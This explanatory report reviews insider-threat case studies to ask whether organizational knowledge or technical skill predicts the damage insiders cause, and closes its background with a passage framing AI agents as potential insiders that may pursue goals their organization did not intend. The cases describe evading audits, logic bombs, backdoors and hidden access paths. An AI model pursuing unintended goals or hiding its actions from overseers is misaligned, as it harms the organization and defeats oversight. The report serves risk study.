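# Organizational Knowledge and Technical Skill as Predictors of Insider Harm, and What They Suggest About AI Agents

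## Insiders, the harm they do and how it is studied

Insider harm is damage to an organization caused by someone it trusted. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who has or had authorized access to the organization's systems, data or premises. Researchers in the United States have collected files on insider crimes since about 2001, recording each insider's job, how the crime worked and what it cost.

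Two of those files show how much the cases can differ. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), a joint report by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University on banking and finance, describes two credit union employees who took money to improve people's credit histories. Updating credit reports was part of their job, so they simply entered false updates, deleting bad marks and adding good ones. The fraud losses exceeded $215,000. The same project's volume on sabotage, also titled *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), describes a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a logic bomb (hidden code that runs at a set time or event)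 deleted the last copy. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off some 80 people.

The administrator's code did so much damage because he knew that the company had one server and one set of tapes, having arranged this himself, and he knew who held the tapes. He had also built and run the whole network alone, so his skill, knowledge and access all contributed to the $10 million loss. The question is whether their effects can be separated. Among insiders who do harm, is greater damage associated with knowledge of the organization, technical skill or length of service? No known study measures knowledge of the organization directly and compares it with skill on the same cases, so every figure relies on a proxy, such as job title, rank, years of service or the method the insider used.

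### Harm and the kinds of insider crime

Harm here means the damage an incident did, usually measured as money lost. It differs from the chance of an incident, since people in a given job might steal often but take little each time.

The financial loss from insider harm is hard to measure. In fraud, the loss is mostly what the insider took or hid. In sabotage, it is mostly the cost of repair. When a logic bomb deleted 10 billion files at a financial services company in 2002, repairing the damage and rebuilding the files cost about $3 million. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), in *Insider Threat Study*, a later report on fraud in US financial services, also separated actual damage (what the victim lost) from potential damage (what the insider could have caused if nobody had caught him).

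Financial losses are also heavily skewed. In the 23 banking incidents that Randazzo and colleagues examined, they ranged from $168 to over $691 million. Among the 80 cases in the 2012 report, one loss of $28 million pulled the average far above the median. A single person can therefore determine the result when average losses are compared between two groups of insiders. Some damage is also not recorded as a dollar amount, such as harm to the victim's reputation, which occurred in about a quarter of the banking incidents.

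Insider crimes fall into three main kinds. Fraud is taking money by deceit, sabotage is damaging systems or operations, and theft of information is taking valuable data such as source code, designs or customer lists. CERT, the computer security program at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that worked on all these studies, counts copying customers' personal details for identity thieves as fraud, but taking source code to a competitor as theft of intellectual property. By 2012 it had collected more than 700 cases, including 145 of sabotage and 98 of intellectual property theft. The three kinds of crime involve different staff and different losses, so a comparison of insiders that combines them partly reflects differences between the crimes rather than between the people.

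### Knowledge, skill, access, authority and tenure

Organizational knowledge is knowing how an organization works in practice, including its procedures, checks, exceptions, timetables and people. One insider told Randazzo and colleagues that the risk of an audit was higher at the end of the month, higher still at the end of the quarter and highest at the end of the year. He timed his illegal activity to avoid those periods. This took no computer skill, and his knowledge would have been of little use at a firm that audited at random.

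Technical skill is ability with computers that would carry over to any organization, such as programming or system administration. The man who wiped the 10 billion files used it to write the logic bomb and distribute it remotely to hundreds of servers. But he also needed to know the business to set the bomb to go off when it would cause the most disruption.

Job titles are a poor guide to skill. Cummings and colleagues found six technical employees among their cases, three on help desks and three programmers. In four of the six cases, the insiders needed no technical method and used the access that came with the job. Conversely, a currency trader in the banking study lost his bank more than $600 million and hid the losses partly by writing much of the software that recorded and audited trades.

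Access is what a person is permitted or able to reach and change, and permission and ability can differ. One credit union fired a system administrator and disabled his account, but it left his remote connection through the firewall open and did not change the master password. He brought the system down for three days. Sometimes a person gains access through knowledge. At one organization, it was common knowledge that the default passwords given to staff were their office numbers.

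Authority is the power a position gives someone to approve, instruct or overrule others. Unlike access to systems, it works through people, so someone can use it to stop an audit without logging in to anything. The currency trader's supervisor also ran the department that audited the trades. When the auditors took their concerns to him, they were told to drop the matter because the trader might become frustrated and quit.

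Tenure is how long the insider had worked for the organization they harmed. It brings knowledge, but it also tends to bring trust, promotion and wider access, so it is an imprecise measure of any one of them. Cummings and colleagues describe an accountant whose employer, pleased with her work, gave her sole charge of two clients' accounts. She put a fake employee on one client's payroll and collected the pay for six years. An insider can also hold high rank without long tenure. A credit union vice president in the same report began charging personal expenses to his corporate card soon after he was hired.

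Security researchers drew most of these distinctions early. A model of the malicious insider from 2000, meant to help red teams (testers who play the attacker) imitate one convincingly, had separate headings for access, knowledge, privileges and skills. Its author assumed that an insider can read all the documentation, can gather more information without arousing suspicion and may have the only accurate account of the target. The author also assumed that an insider may not need administrator rights and may recruit someone who has them. The headings overlap, because skills included expertise in the organization's own system and familiarity with the target, and much of that is organizational knowledge. The author asked other researchers for hard data to support or refute the model's assumptions.

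### What it means to predict insider harm

A claim that a trait predicts insider harm may be about who offends, how they do it, or how much harm they cause. These claims are easy to confuse.

Employers most want to know who is likely to offend. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, collects facts about insiders' jobs and roles and hopes to learn which types of people are more likely to become insider threats. Data on offenders alone cannot show this, because they leave out everyone who held the same job and did nothing. For example, women made up 44 of the 67 insiders studied by Cummings and colleagues, who cautioned that the number may only reflect how many women held such jobs in the organizations they studied. The researchers treat an event or condition that precedes a crime as a sign of higher risk only after a comparison with controls.

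A claim about method describes how an insider carried out the act. For example, insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the banking incidents. This helps a bank decide what to monitor, but it doesn't show whether a more skilled insider in the same position would have cost the bank more.

A claim about cost compares insiders who did harm with one another, to see whether those with more of a given trait did more damage. The question of whether knowledge or skill makes an insider more harmful is about cost, and evidence for the other claims does not transfer to it. Technical staff could be rare among fraudsters, use plain methods when they do steal, and still cause the largest losses, or the smallest. A collection of known offenders can in principle be used to test a claim about cost, since the test compares incidents with other incidents. How well it can be used for this depends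 on how the cases got into it.

### Case files, surveys and simulations

The largest body of evidence comes from coded case files. In 2002 Secret Service behavioral psychologists and CERT security specialists gathered about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in US critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, telecommunications and government. They found the cases through news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's own computer fraud investigations. They read investigative and court records and interviewed people involved, working backward in each case from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. For the sabotage volume alone, they spoke to representatives of 25 companies and 39 law enforcement or prosecuting agencies, and to one insider.

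The researchers then answered several hundred questions about every case, under eight headings. One heading covered the insider's technical expertise and interests, but none covered the insider's knowledge of the organization, although some of this information appears in the notes on planning or on the weaknesses the insider exploited. A reader of the files can therefore look up whether an insider was a programmer, but has to infer from the story whether he knew when the auditors came.

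CERT later added over 550 more cases. By 2012 its staff were working from a codebook that defined each item with examples. A second coder checked each finished case against the source documents for details the first had missed, and the software flagged blank fields so that someone had to fill them in or mark them unknown. The database covers the organization, the insider and the incident, with fields for position, access, tenure, technical methods, concealment and financial impact. The Software Engineering Institute has since published a vocabulary for recording insider incidents, which describes the insider's job by function, occupation, level of access and type of employment. The institute's collection may now exceed 3,000 incidents, though the only source for that number is Insider Threat Analyst's *Annotated Bibliography*, a web page with no named author.

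These are known incidents, and most were prosecuted. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes every insider in the collection as someone whom a US court found guilty. The early samples were slightly broader, since prosecutors charged 90% of the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied, and one city employee who deleted files after losing a promotion resigned without charges. Cummings and colleagues point out that many victims never go to court because the crime is hard to prove, the sum is small, sentences are mild or the publicity would hurt them. Cases with small losses are therefore less likely to enter the files. If clerks commit many petty frauds that nobody prosecutes, the files will overstate the damage a typical dishonest clerk does, which will distort comparisons between clerks and administrators. The files also lack a comparison group of insiders who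 did no harm.

Surveys capture some incidents that never reach court. Some collect anonymous reports from organizations on how many incidents they had and what these cost, which gives frequencies and totals but little about the person responsible for each loss. Surveys of fraud examiners, the specialists companies bring in to investigate, are more useful for studying damage because they ask each examiner to describe a case, including the offender's position and years of service and the amount lost, whether or not anyone went to prison. However, the data depend on the examiner's account and choice of case, with no court record to check them against.

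Some research on insiders uses simulations. In a double-blind experiment at MITRE, a US research organization, volunteer employees played either malicious or innocent insiders seeking similar information, and the two groups went about it somewhat differently. CERT has also built computer models of how insider crimes unfold. *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat*, which presents one of them, calls technical employees possibly the most dangerous because of their "intimate knowledge", a phrase that covers both skill and knowledge. Other researchers train detection software on the CERT dataset, which contains artificial records of employees' computer use; Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that did so. Simulations help with detecting insiders, but because nobody in them loses real money, they add very little on what makes one insider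 costlier than another.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal with limited human direction. Assessments of these agents rely heavily on raw capability, measured by general tests of coding, hacking, research or long tasks. One such measure is the task horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. People who assess AI risk have turned to insider research because companies and governments now give these agents real permissions inside their own networks. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI models, like human insiders, may pursue a goal the organization did not intend. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that some of the methods for managing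 human insiders also work for AIs. An essay in Lawfare acknowledges that AI models do not betray anyone for money or ideology, but compares them to insiders because organizations give them tasks, access and discretion, as they would an employee. General tests of capability do not measure what an agent in that position knows about the organization.

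## How knowledge of the organization served fraud and theft

Researchers at CERT and the US Secret Service found that most insider fraud took little computer skill, both in bank and government cases from 1996 to 2002 and in financial cases after 2005. It is harder to show that knowledge of the organization took the place of skill. Some insiders got past a check because they knew how it worked, but others met no real check and used the screens their job gave them. The case files also contain much better evidence of how insiders took the money than of why some insiders caused larger losses than others.

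### How little computer skill the crimes took

The 2004 banking study by Randazzo and colleagues covers 23 incidents and 26 insiders. Fifteen were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. Simple commands were enough in most cases, and insiders ran a script or program in only 9%. They used spoofing (posing as someone else on a network) or flooding (overloading a system with requests) in 13%. There was no evidence that anyone had scanned the computers for weaknesses beforehand, which is often how an outside hacker starts. The insider was an authorized user with an active account in 78% of the incidents.

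Few of these people had technical jobs. Randazzo and colleagues put the share at 23%, which would be six of the 26, but they also write that only four insiders held technical positions and that those four carried out the four acts of sabotage. If four is the right number, nobody with a technical job committed any of the frauds or thefts.

The pattern was similar in government offices. In the government volume of the *Insider Threat Study*, Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008) examined 36 incidents, including 21 frauds, involving 38 insiders. About 58% of the insiders worked in administrative or support jobs, as data entry clerks, typists, customer service representatives and bookkeepers, and 26% had technical jobs. Four in five used only ordinary user commands. But the researchers classed 28% of the incidents as technically sophisticated because the insider had, for example, used a script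 or created an unauthorized account. Those incidents include sabotage, and the study gives no separate figure for fraud.

The 2012 study of financial fraud is larger and more recent, with 67 insider cases and 13 in which outsiders acted alone. Cummings and colleagues attributed 57 of the 80 cases to authorized use or a non-technical way around an authorized process. In 52 of the 57, the person used access that an organization had granted at some point. In the other five, the person got around the process, for example by altering bank statements and delivering them to the customer by hand. Only six cases involved someone with a technical job, while 65 did not, and the researchers could not classify the other nine. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) presents a later count from CERT's collection, in which 77% of fraudsters held non-technical jobs and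 10% held technical ones. That count draws on the same growing database, so it updates the earlier result more than it independently confirms it.

How the researchers chose their cases could bias these figures in either direction. Cummings and colleagues left out tellers who simply pocketed cash, which tilts their sample toward crimes that involved a computer, yet technical staff are still rare in it. But insiders skilled enough to rewrite the logs may be missing from the case files because they were never caught. The studies also don't report what share of all staff held technical jobs, so technical employees might make up 8% of the fraudsters only because they make up about 8% of the workforce.

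### What the insiders knew

The banking study also provides the figure that comes closest to measuring organizational knowledge. In 70% of the incidents, insiders exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications, processes or procedures. Randazzo and colleagues give the examples of checks that enforce a business rule and authorized overrides, which let an employee set a rule aside for a good reason. The category is broad because it combines software with office routine, and it overlaps with the 61% of cases in which insiders exploited weaknesses in the design of hardware, software or a network. A person can also use a weakness without understanding much about the organization, for example, when everyone knows that the default password is an office number.

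Individual cases show more clearly what insiders knew. One insider avoided committing his crimes at the end of the month, quarter and year because he had worked out that auditors were likely to look then. The risk was real, since auditing and monitoring caught 22% of the insiders in the study. But customers detected 35%, and knowing the audit schedule would not have protected him from a customer who read her statement. The researchers don't report how much he took, so his case shows how he avoided detection but not whether doing so increased the loss.

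Another insider worked for a company that supplied credit card terminals to shops. He called the card company's help desk, posing as a distraught employee of a real merchant whose terminal had broken, and the staff gave him the authentication details he needed. He then reprogrammed a terminal to credit his own card. Reprogramming it took some familiarity with the equipment, which his job would have given him, while the call depended on knowing what requests the help desk received and what story its staff would accept.

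Half the insiders in the government study exploited weaknesses in business processes. At one motor vehicle department, staff used pre-authorized forms, which left a gap in the checks for valid identification. An employee used this gap to get false paperwork approved in advance, then completed the licenses herself because she knew the electronic steps. Her group used the licenses to open lines of credit at car dealerships and furniture stores, which lost $250,000.

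At another agency, two claims representatives issued identity documents to 151 people who had no right to them. Staff were supposed to confirm each applicant's identity in a second agency's database, but someone who visited both agencies on the same day might not be in it yet. The pair also sold personal data for credit card fraud, with losses of more than $43,500.

The largest loss in the government study, more than $3 million, began with a customer service representative who could cancel bills for legitimate reasons, within limits. When his supervisor went on extended sick leave, he got hold of her password and used her higher authority to cut people's bills for a fee. After a promotion moved him to a department without access to the billing computers, he recruited a junior colleague from his old office, who continued the scheme on a supervisor's unsecured computer while the supervisor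 was out of the room. The scheme ran for 18 months, until a quality check found 32 alterations above a certain size with no explanation attached. The agency recovered almost all the money. He knew who was away, whose computer was unsecured and who would help, but he either didn't know about that check or ignored it.

Few of these insiders needed to know much about computer security. Randazzo and colleagues report that 39% of the 26 bank insiders were unaware of their organization's technical security measures, which is half of the 20 for whom they had this information. One of the unaware insiders may have been the manager of a credit card account who changed the address on the account, ordered a new card and PIN, withdrew cash and then restored the old address. He knew how the company issued cards, but its audit logs recorded the changes. In the government study, 60% of insiders knew about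 the security measures, and half took technical steps to hide their actions or identity. The government insiders were therefore better informed about security than the bank insiders, but the two samples are too small and mixed to show why.

### Fraud that took no special knowledge

One finding weakens the case for organizational knowledge as a predictor of insider harm. Cummings and colleagues found that many insiders committed fraud by sending wire transfers through the bank's usual system. The researchers say this required neither much technical sophistication nor "extensive knowledge of the control mechanisms". The insiders used the system the same way as everyone else who made transfers, but for a dishonest purpose.

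A case at another bank shows that an insider may need to know little about the organization. A temporary employee processed large cash deposits and put them in the vault in the bank's own deposit bags. She made fake bags with the company's system, swapped them for real ones and kept the cash. In three months she took 12 bags holding more than $92,000. All 12 customers complained that their deposits had not appeared, but the bank did not investigate until the twelfth complaint. She can't have had long to learn how the bank worked, and she was able to keep stealing because nobody followed up on the earlier complaints.

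Unlike an outsider, she and the wire clerks knew which system to use and what a normal transaction looked like. This helps explain why insiders can do things that outsiders find hard. But everyone in the same job knows these things, so they cannot explain why one dishonest clerk costs a bank $50,000 and another costs it $500,000. For knowledge to predict damage among insiders, some of them must know more than their colleagues, and the difference must affect how much they take or how long they go uncaught. That was true of the man who avoided the audits but not of the deposit-bag thief.

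### Cases that needed both

The hardest case to classify is the currency trader who wrote much of the software that recorded and audited his trades. He had a college minor in computer science, and he kept changing the software to hide his illegal trades as his methods changed. Auditors found the illegal trades nearly impossible to detect.

The banking study describes a currency trader who used his programming skill to build the concealment and his knowledge of the firm to decide what to conceal and from whom. A better programmer who had just joined would not have known which records the auditors relied on, and a trader who knew the auditors well but couldn't program would have had to deceive them some other way. The firm had also given him access by having him write its controls. Because he had skill, knowledge and access, his case doesn't show whether knowledge or skill mattered more. His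 case also can't be matched to a loss, because the study does not say whether he was the currency trader it describes as losing more than $600 million.

According to Miller's slides, one trader committed fraud without such software. After another company acquired his employer, it was no longer clear who supervised him, and he began to lose money. He convinced co-workers not to track and validate his trades, and he took advantage of the firm's practice of not recording trading calls. He earned $650,000 in bonuses through the fraud, and a court ordered him to pay $700 million in restitution. The restitution is close to the largest loss in the 2004 study, so the two accounts may well describe the same incident. If so, one of the costliest frauds in the files depended in part on persuading colleagues to skip a routine check.

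In another of Miller's cases, a manager stole almost $50 million over nearly 20 years by issuing close to 250 fraudulent refund checks to fake companies. When the employer had the option of a new computer system with better controls, the manager persuaded senior staff to keep the old one. At least nine colleagues unknowingly helped with the fraud. The scheme took no programming, but the manager had to understand what the new controls would do and have influence over the decision, so rank may have mattered as much as knowledge.

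Technical employees also relied on their knowledge of the business. A lead software developer at a credit card company knew that its rewards program stopped corporate accounts from earning points because they would accumulate so many, and this showed him where to look. He guessed a co-worker's password, installed a backdoor (a hidden way around a program's checks) and linked his own accounts to those of several companies. He collected about 46 million points and turned some of them into $300,000 before the company's fraud investigators caught him.

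An insider at a lottery agency claimed $63,000 in prizes on 126 tickets over a year and a half. Each ticket was so damaged that the shop could not read its codes and had to look it up in the lottery's computer, which listed it as a winner. Backup tapes later showed that none of the tickets had been winners in the original data. Changing the data would have been useless to someone who didn't know that shops looked up damaged tickets in the computer.

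### What the losses say about each job

Neither these cases nor the banking study shows which kind of insider does more damage in general. Losses passed $500,000 in 30% of the banking incidents, but Randazzo and colleagues do not break losses down by job or method. Government losses were mostly smaller. Of the government organizations that lost money, 38% lost less than $20,000 and only 8% lost more than $300,000. Clerks in both sectors used similar methods, so the difference in losses probably has more to do with how much money the clerks could reach than with what they knew.

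Cummings and colleagues come closest to a comparison by cost. They grouped non-managerial insiders by job and averaged what each group cost its employers.

| Job group | People | Average damage | Average length of fraud | Average damage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | $472,096 | 41 months | $11,627 |
| Customer service | 14 | $191,338 | 10 months | $18,350 |
| Technical | 4 | $104,430 | 26 months | $4,041 |
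| Analysts | 3 | $54,785 | 20 months | $2,785 |

On average, the accountants caused losses more than four times as large as those caused by technical employees, and customer service staff caused losses nearly twice as large. If a person's job indicates the kind of ability they have, this suggests that knowledge of the business is associated with larger losses than technical skill is.

However, the groups are too small for their averages to be strong evidence. If one of the four technical employees had taken about $1.5 million more, the technical average would have matched the accountants'. Losses of that size do occur, as the $28 million case shows. The table lists four technical employees, but elsewhere the study reports six cases involving technical staff and does not explain the difference.

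The table also leaves out three people whose jobs fitted none of the groups. The average for all 30 non-managers was $287,792. If that figure and the group averages cover the same people, the missing three cost about $2.5 million in total, or nearly $850,000 each. That would make them the most expensive group, but the study does not identify their jobs.

Accountants took less per month than customer service staff, but their frauds cost more in total because they lasted four times as long. Cummings and colleagues explain that accountants were often "the first and last line of defense" for proper accounting. They suggest that customer service staff were easier to audit and less able to explain away what they had done. This is consistent with what one would expect if organizational knowledge raises the cost of a fraud by helping the insider go undetected for longer. But the accountants could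 also transfer funds and often had access to personal data, so their position alone may explain the losses.

Across all cases with known dates, frauds that lasted 32 months or more cost about $479,000 on average, against about $382,750 for shorter ones, though the researchers caution that the correlation is not definitive. Excluding one extreme case, the long frauds involved an average of 58 thefts each. Small thefts can stay below the amount at which a manager has to approve a transaction. An insider who knows that amount can plan around it, but one who is merely cautious may also take small sums, and the researchers do not distinguish between the two.

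### Taking what they had worked on

Theft of information depends on a different kind of knowledge. The thief must know which files are valuable and where they are, but needs to know little about how the organization checks its staff. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, studied 48 cases prosecuted in US courts. In 27 of them, the insider acted mainly alone to take information to a new job or his own business. The researchers call these people Entitled Independents because many seemed to feel that the material was theirs.

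Three-quarters of the 27 took information from their own area of responsibility, and 37% had helped to develop what they took. About 41% had signed an intellectual property agreement with their employer. After losing his job, one man broke into his former employer's office to see whether the company had made progress on a product he had worked on.

These figures are weaker evidence that knowledge mattered than they first appear. People who work on a product know its value, but they can also open its files every day, and an employee who steals will usually take what is at hand. Many of these insiders had no clear plan, and more than a third took the information in case they ever needed it, which does not suggest careful use of inside knowledge. In the other 21 cases, which Moore and colleagues label Ambitious Leader, the insider plans the theft and increases his access along the way. The researchers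 say they cannot generalize any of their results with confidence to other thefts, and the figures above do not compare the losses caused by people who took their own work with the losses caused by people who took someone else's.

Copying very valuable information can be trivial. A CERT book extract published by InformIT describes an employee who copied trade secrets worth $40 million to removable media and used them in a side business she had started with her husband. The company's loss may differ from that value.

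Technical skill did not always help. Miller describes an employee of a financial firm who bypassed its network security and installed several virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one) to send out trading data. The IT department noticed an unusual number of files on his machine and unusual transfers from it. He then tried to erase several hard drives and have an accomplice get rid of them. The firm's damages exceeded $1 million. His methods may have let him take more data, but they also left traces that the IT department could recognize.

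### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

The harm from theft can also depend on what somebody else does with the information. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed a theft of customer data in a filing with US regulators in May 2025. According to TipRanks' *Coinbase says some user data stolen in cyberattack*, which follows the company's account, an unknown person emailed Coinbase on May 11, claimed to have customer data and internal documents, and demanded money to keep them private. Coinbase said this person appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect the information from internal systems they had access to for their jobs.

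Reuters (2025) reported that the thieves got names, addresses and emails, but no passwords or login details. Criminals used such data to contact customers and trick them into sending money. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom (Fortune, 2025) and instead offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attackers (Security Boulevard, *Coinbase Says Breach May Cost $400 Million, Issues $20 Million Bounty*, 2025). The company expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairing the damage and repaying customers, but said the estimate could rise or fall.

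Coinbase's support agents do not seem to have needed technical skill, since they copied data from tools they used every day. They also had little power, and the newsletter writer Molly White cites reports that they earned less than $5,000 a year. In the older fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, the median loss was $52,339 when personal data was involved and $186,000 when it was not. But one ring of call center employees in their study cost a financial institution more than $2.2 million by printing customers' records and passing them to an outsider. The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach* (2025) reported that the theft affected up to 1% of the customers who traded each month, so the number of records that support staff could open helps to explain the expected cost.

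The outsiders, meanwhile, had good reason to want organizational knowledge. The stolen documents included material on Coinbase's customer-service and account-management systems, which would help an impostor sound like a real support agent. The agents who sold it didn't need to understand its value or how the criminals would use it. If the expected cost is about right, employees with little skill, and perhaps no unusual knowledge, enabled one of the most expensive insider thefts on record by passing company information to people who could exploit it.

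## Technical skill in sabotage

Most saboteurs held technical jobs, while few fraudsters did. The 2005 sabotage volume of the *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney et al.) examined 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organization or hurt a particular person. Of these insiders, 86% held technical jobs: 38% were system administrators, 21% programmers, 14% engineers, and 14% IT specialists. This is the strongest evidence that technical skill matters to insider harm, but it concerns who commits sabotage. The same cases show little sign that the most skilled saboteurs did the most damage.

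### Who commits sabotage

The 86% partly reflects where the incidents happened, since about 63% of the victim organizations were in information and telecommunications, a sector that employs many technical people. As in the fraud studies, the share of all staff who held technical jobs is unknown.

A later volume of the *Insider Threat Study*, by Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008), allows a rough check. It covers 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications. Of these, 24 were purely sabotage, six combined sabotage with theft of intellectual property, and the rest were fraud, theft or both. Technical employees made up 63% of the 57 insiders. These insiders worked in the sector where most of the sabotage happened, so the lower figure suggests that technical staff are linked to sabotage in particular, and are not just numerous in that sector. The two samples overlap heavily,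 though. For example, both include a network manager who shut down his former company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days.

Technical jobs also come with access. Employers gave 57% of the saboteurs system administrator rights when they hired them, and gave another 33% other privileged access. A technical job title therefore indicates access as much as skill. One programmer had administrator rights even though running the system wasn't his job, and he used them to plant a logic bomb that cut off customers. He would have done less harm with his programming skill if he hadn't had those rights.

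Technical employees also committed all four acts of sabotage in the 2004 banking study. Randazzo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their sample had four technical insiders or six, but another of their figures supports six. They report that managers found 33% of the technical insiders difficult, which would be two out of six, or one out of three if information was missing for one of four. If there were six, the other two committed fraud or theft.

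The four banking cases are almost certainly already in the 2005 total, so they should not be added to it. Banking and finance accounts for 8% of the 49 incidents, or four, and the credit union that lost its system for three days appears in both studies.

### Simple methods in skilled hands

Keeney and colleagues classed 39% of the saboteurs as using at least one relatively sophisticated method. The other 61% used only ordinary commands, information they got from other people, or gaps in physical security. Even the 39% figure may overstate how much skill the attacks took, because the sophisticated category includes running a toolkit that somebody else wrote as well as writing a program.

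Of the 28 saboteurs whose programming ability was known, 24 (86%) could write code or scripts. But only about 19 of all 49 saboteurs used a sophisticated method, so at least five who could program chose a simpler one.

In 57% of the incidents, insiders exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications, processes or procedures, compared with 70% in the banking study. This category is too broad to measure organizational knowledge well, but it suggests that technical staff often took advantage of the same kinds of carelessness as clerks did.

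Some of the individual cases took almost no skill. A lead developer had made sure that he held the only copy of the source code for an important application. After the company demoted him and cut his pay, he erased his work laptop, including the code, knowing that nobody else had a copy. The company took several months to recover the code from him and could not update the software in the meantime.

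Another saboteur deleted critical data that he knew had no backup, because he was in charge of backups. A third, fired from a cancer research project, returned after hours. His entry card no longer worked, but a colleague who thought it was faulty let him in. He deleted 18 months of data from the project's only computer.

More sophisticated tools did not always lead to damage. One insider planted a logic bomb and altered the logs to make it look as if his supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, and he used it only as evidence against the supervisor, whom he blamed for a network failure he had just repaired.

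### A model of how sabotage develops

CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak later tried to explain how an employee comes to commit sabotage. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (2008) presents their system dynamics model, which maps how the parts of a problem affect one another over time, including the loops in which an effect strengthens its own cause. They based the model on the 30 of the 49 sabotage cases whose files had enough information.

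The model starts with an employee who grows used to some freedom or control, such as running the network as he likes. If managers are lax, he comes to expect more of it. Then he loses it, perhaps because the company hires a stricter supervisor, passes him over for promotion or fires him. He becomes disgruntled, which usually shows first in his behavior, such as missed work or quarrels with colleagues. Managers may respond with a reprimand or a demotion. This calms some people but makes others angrier, and the researchers think the difference depends largely on the person's existing disposition.

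If the disgruntlement continues, the employee starts preparing an attack. He may also collect what Moore and colleagues call unknown access paths, which are ways into important systems that the organization doesn't know he has. These help him hide his preparations, which may embolden him to prepare more. Managers who trust their staff tend to monitor them less, so they find fewer warning signs and trust their staff even more.

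An access path can start out known to the organization and later be forgotten. In one of the paper's examples, a manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period and keeps no record of it. When the manager forgets or resigns, the organization no longer knows that the developer can get in. The developer needed no skill to get this access, and he keeps it because of poor record-keeping.

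None of the diagrams in the main text has a variable for skill, which is surprising because an earlier paper from the same project called technical employees possibly the most dangerous. Skill is implicit in them, since someone has to be able to set up a hidden account before he can use one. But nearly all the saboteurs had that ability, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. The researchers say that some preparations, such as tampering with backups and leaving fewer spare copies of important software, increase the potential damage. These steps take access and some knowledge of what the organization depends on.

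The case figures agree closely with the model. All 30 insiders had unmet expectations, 97% had experienced a stressful event, and 75% had created access paths that their organization didn't know about. However, the model was built from these cases, so the agreement isn't an independent test. The files also leave out disgruntled administrators who did nothing, and researchers who know that a man wiped a server may be quicker to see a grievance in his past. Moore and colleagues say their findings cannot be generalized with any confidence to other cases. The model describes how an attack comes about but doesn't estimate how much it will cost.

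### Recent prosecutions

Davis Lu's case follows the model closely. He worked as a software developer at Eaton, a power management company, from 2007 to 2019. According to the US Department of Justice, which announced his four-year prison sentence in August 2025, a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access. He then planted code that crashed servers, along with a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if Eaton disabled his account. The kill switch activated in September 2019, when Eaton put him on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide. The department put the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

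Lu needed programming skill, and he could still change software his colleagues relied on after the company reduced his access. He also counted on the company to disable his account when it dismissed him, but nearly every company does this, so he needed no special inside knowledge to expect it.

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who are brothers, worked for a contractor that provided software and services to US federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced their indictment, which alleges that Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information after the contractor fired both brothers that February. Prosecutors say that about a minute after deleting one of the databases, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. If the allegation is true, he turned to the tool for part of the technical skill he needed, but it could not have given him the database access he had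 through his job.

### What sabotage cost

Keeney and colleagues grouped the victims by how much they lost. The table below combines some of their bands and compares them with losses from all insider crimes in the 2008 study of information technology and telecommunications, recalculated as shares of its 52 incidents. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Financial loss | Sabotage, all sectors | All insider crimes, IT and telecommunications |
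|---|---|---|
| None or unknown | 19% | 19% |
| $1 to $20,000 | 42% | 33% |
| $20,001 to $100,000 | 20% | 13% |
| $100,001 to $300,000 | 9% | 12% |
| $300,001 to $1 million | 0% | 12% |
| More than $1 million | 11% | 12% |

Most organizations in the 2005 study lost little or no money to sabotage: 42% lost $20,000 or less, and about another fifth reported no financial loss. Only 11% (about five organizations) lost more than $1 million.

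The samples are too different to show whether fraud costs more than sabotage. Losses passed $500,000 in 30% of the banking incidents and 11% of the sabotage cases, but the banks in the 2004 study handled far more money than most of the sabotage victims, many of which were small. Of the 46 victims whose size Keeney and colleagues knew, 19 had no more than 100 employees. The banking sample also includes four acts of sabotage. The 2012 fraud study is hard to compare too, because it covers a different period and reports averages, which can't be calculated from the bands in the table.

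The losses also consist of different things, mostly stolen money in fraud and repair costs in sabotage, and some harm is never given a dollar value. Keeney and colleagues give no dollar figure for the 18 months of lost cancer data, for example. Sabotage disrupted operations at three-quarters of the victims and damaged the reputations of 28%, and 35% of the incidents harmed a specific person.

In one case from the 2008 study, an employee of a telecommunications company created a crisis so that he could impress his new supervisor by fixing it. He used a contractor's badge to enter the control room, where the computers were already logged in with administrator rights, and brought down the system that gave emergency operators a caller's address. He also stole 55 backup tapes, some of them from a separate storage site. Most areas switched to regional emergency systems, but some had no backup,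 and the company's loss of over $200,000 doesn't include the risk to people who called for help there. He needed to know where the tapes were, but he needed little computer skill because other people had left the computers logged in.

### Why similar attacks cost different amounts

The cost of sabotage depends heavily on whether the organization can restore what it lost. A software engineer deleted several critical files from his former company's manufacturing system, but the company reloaded them from backups and lost only a little over four hours of production. The defense manufacturer, whose administrator had left it no backups, lost more than $10 million.

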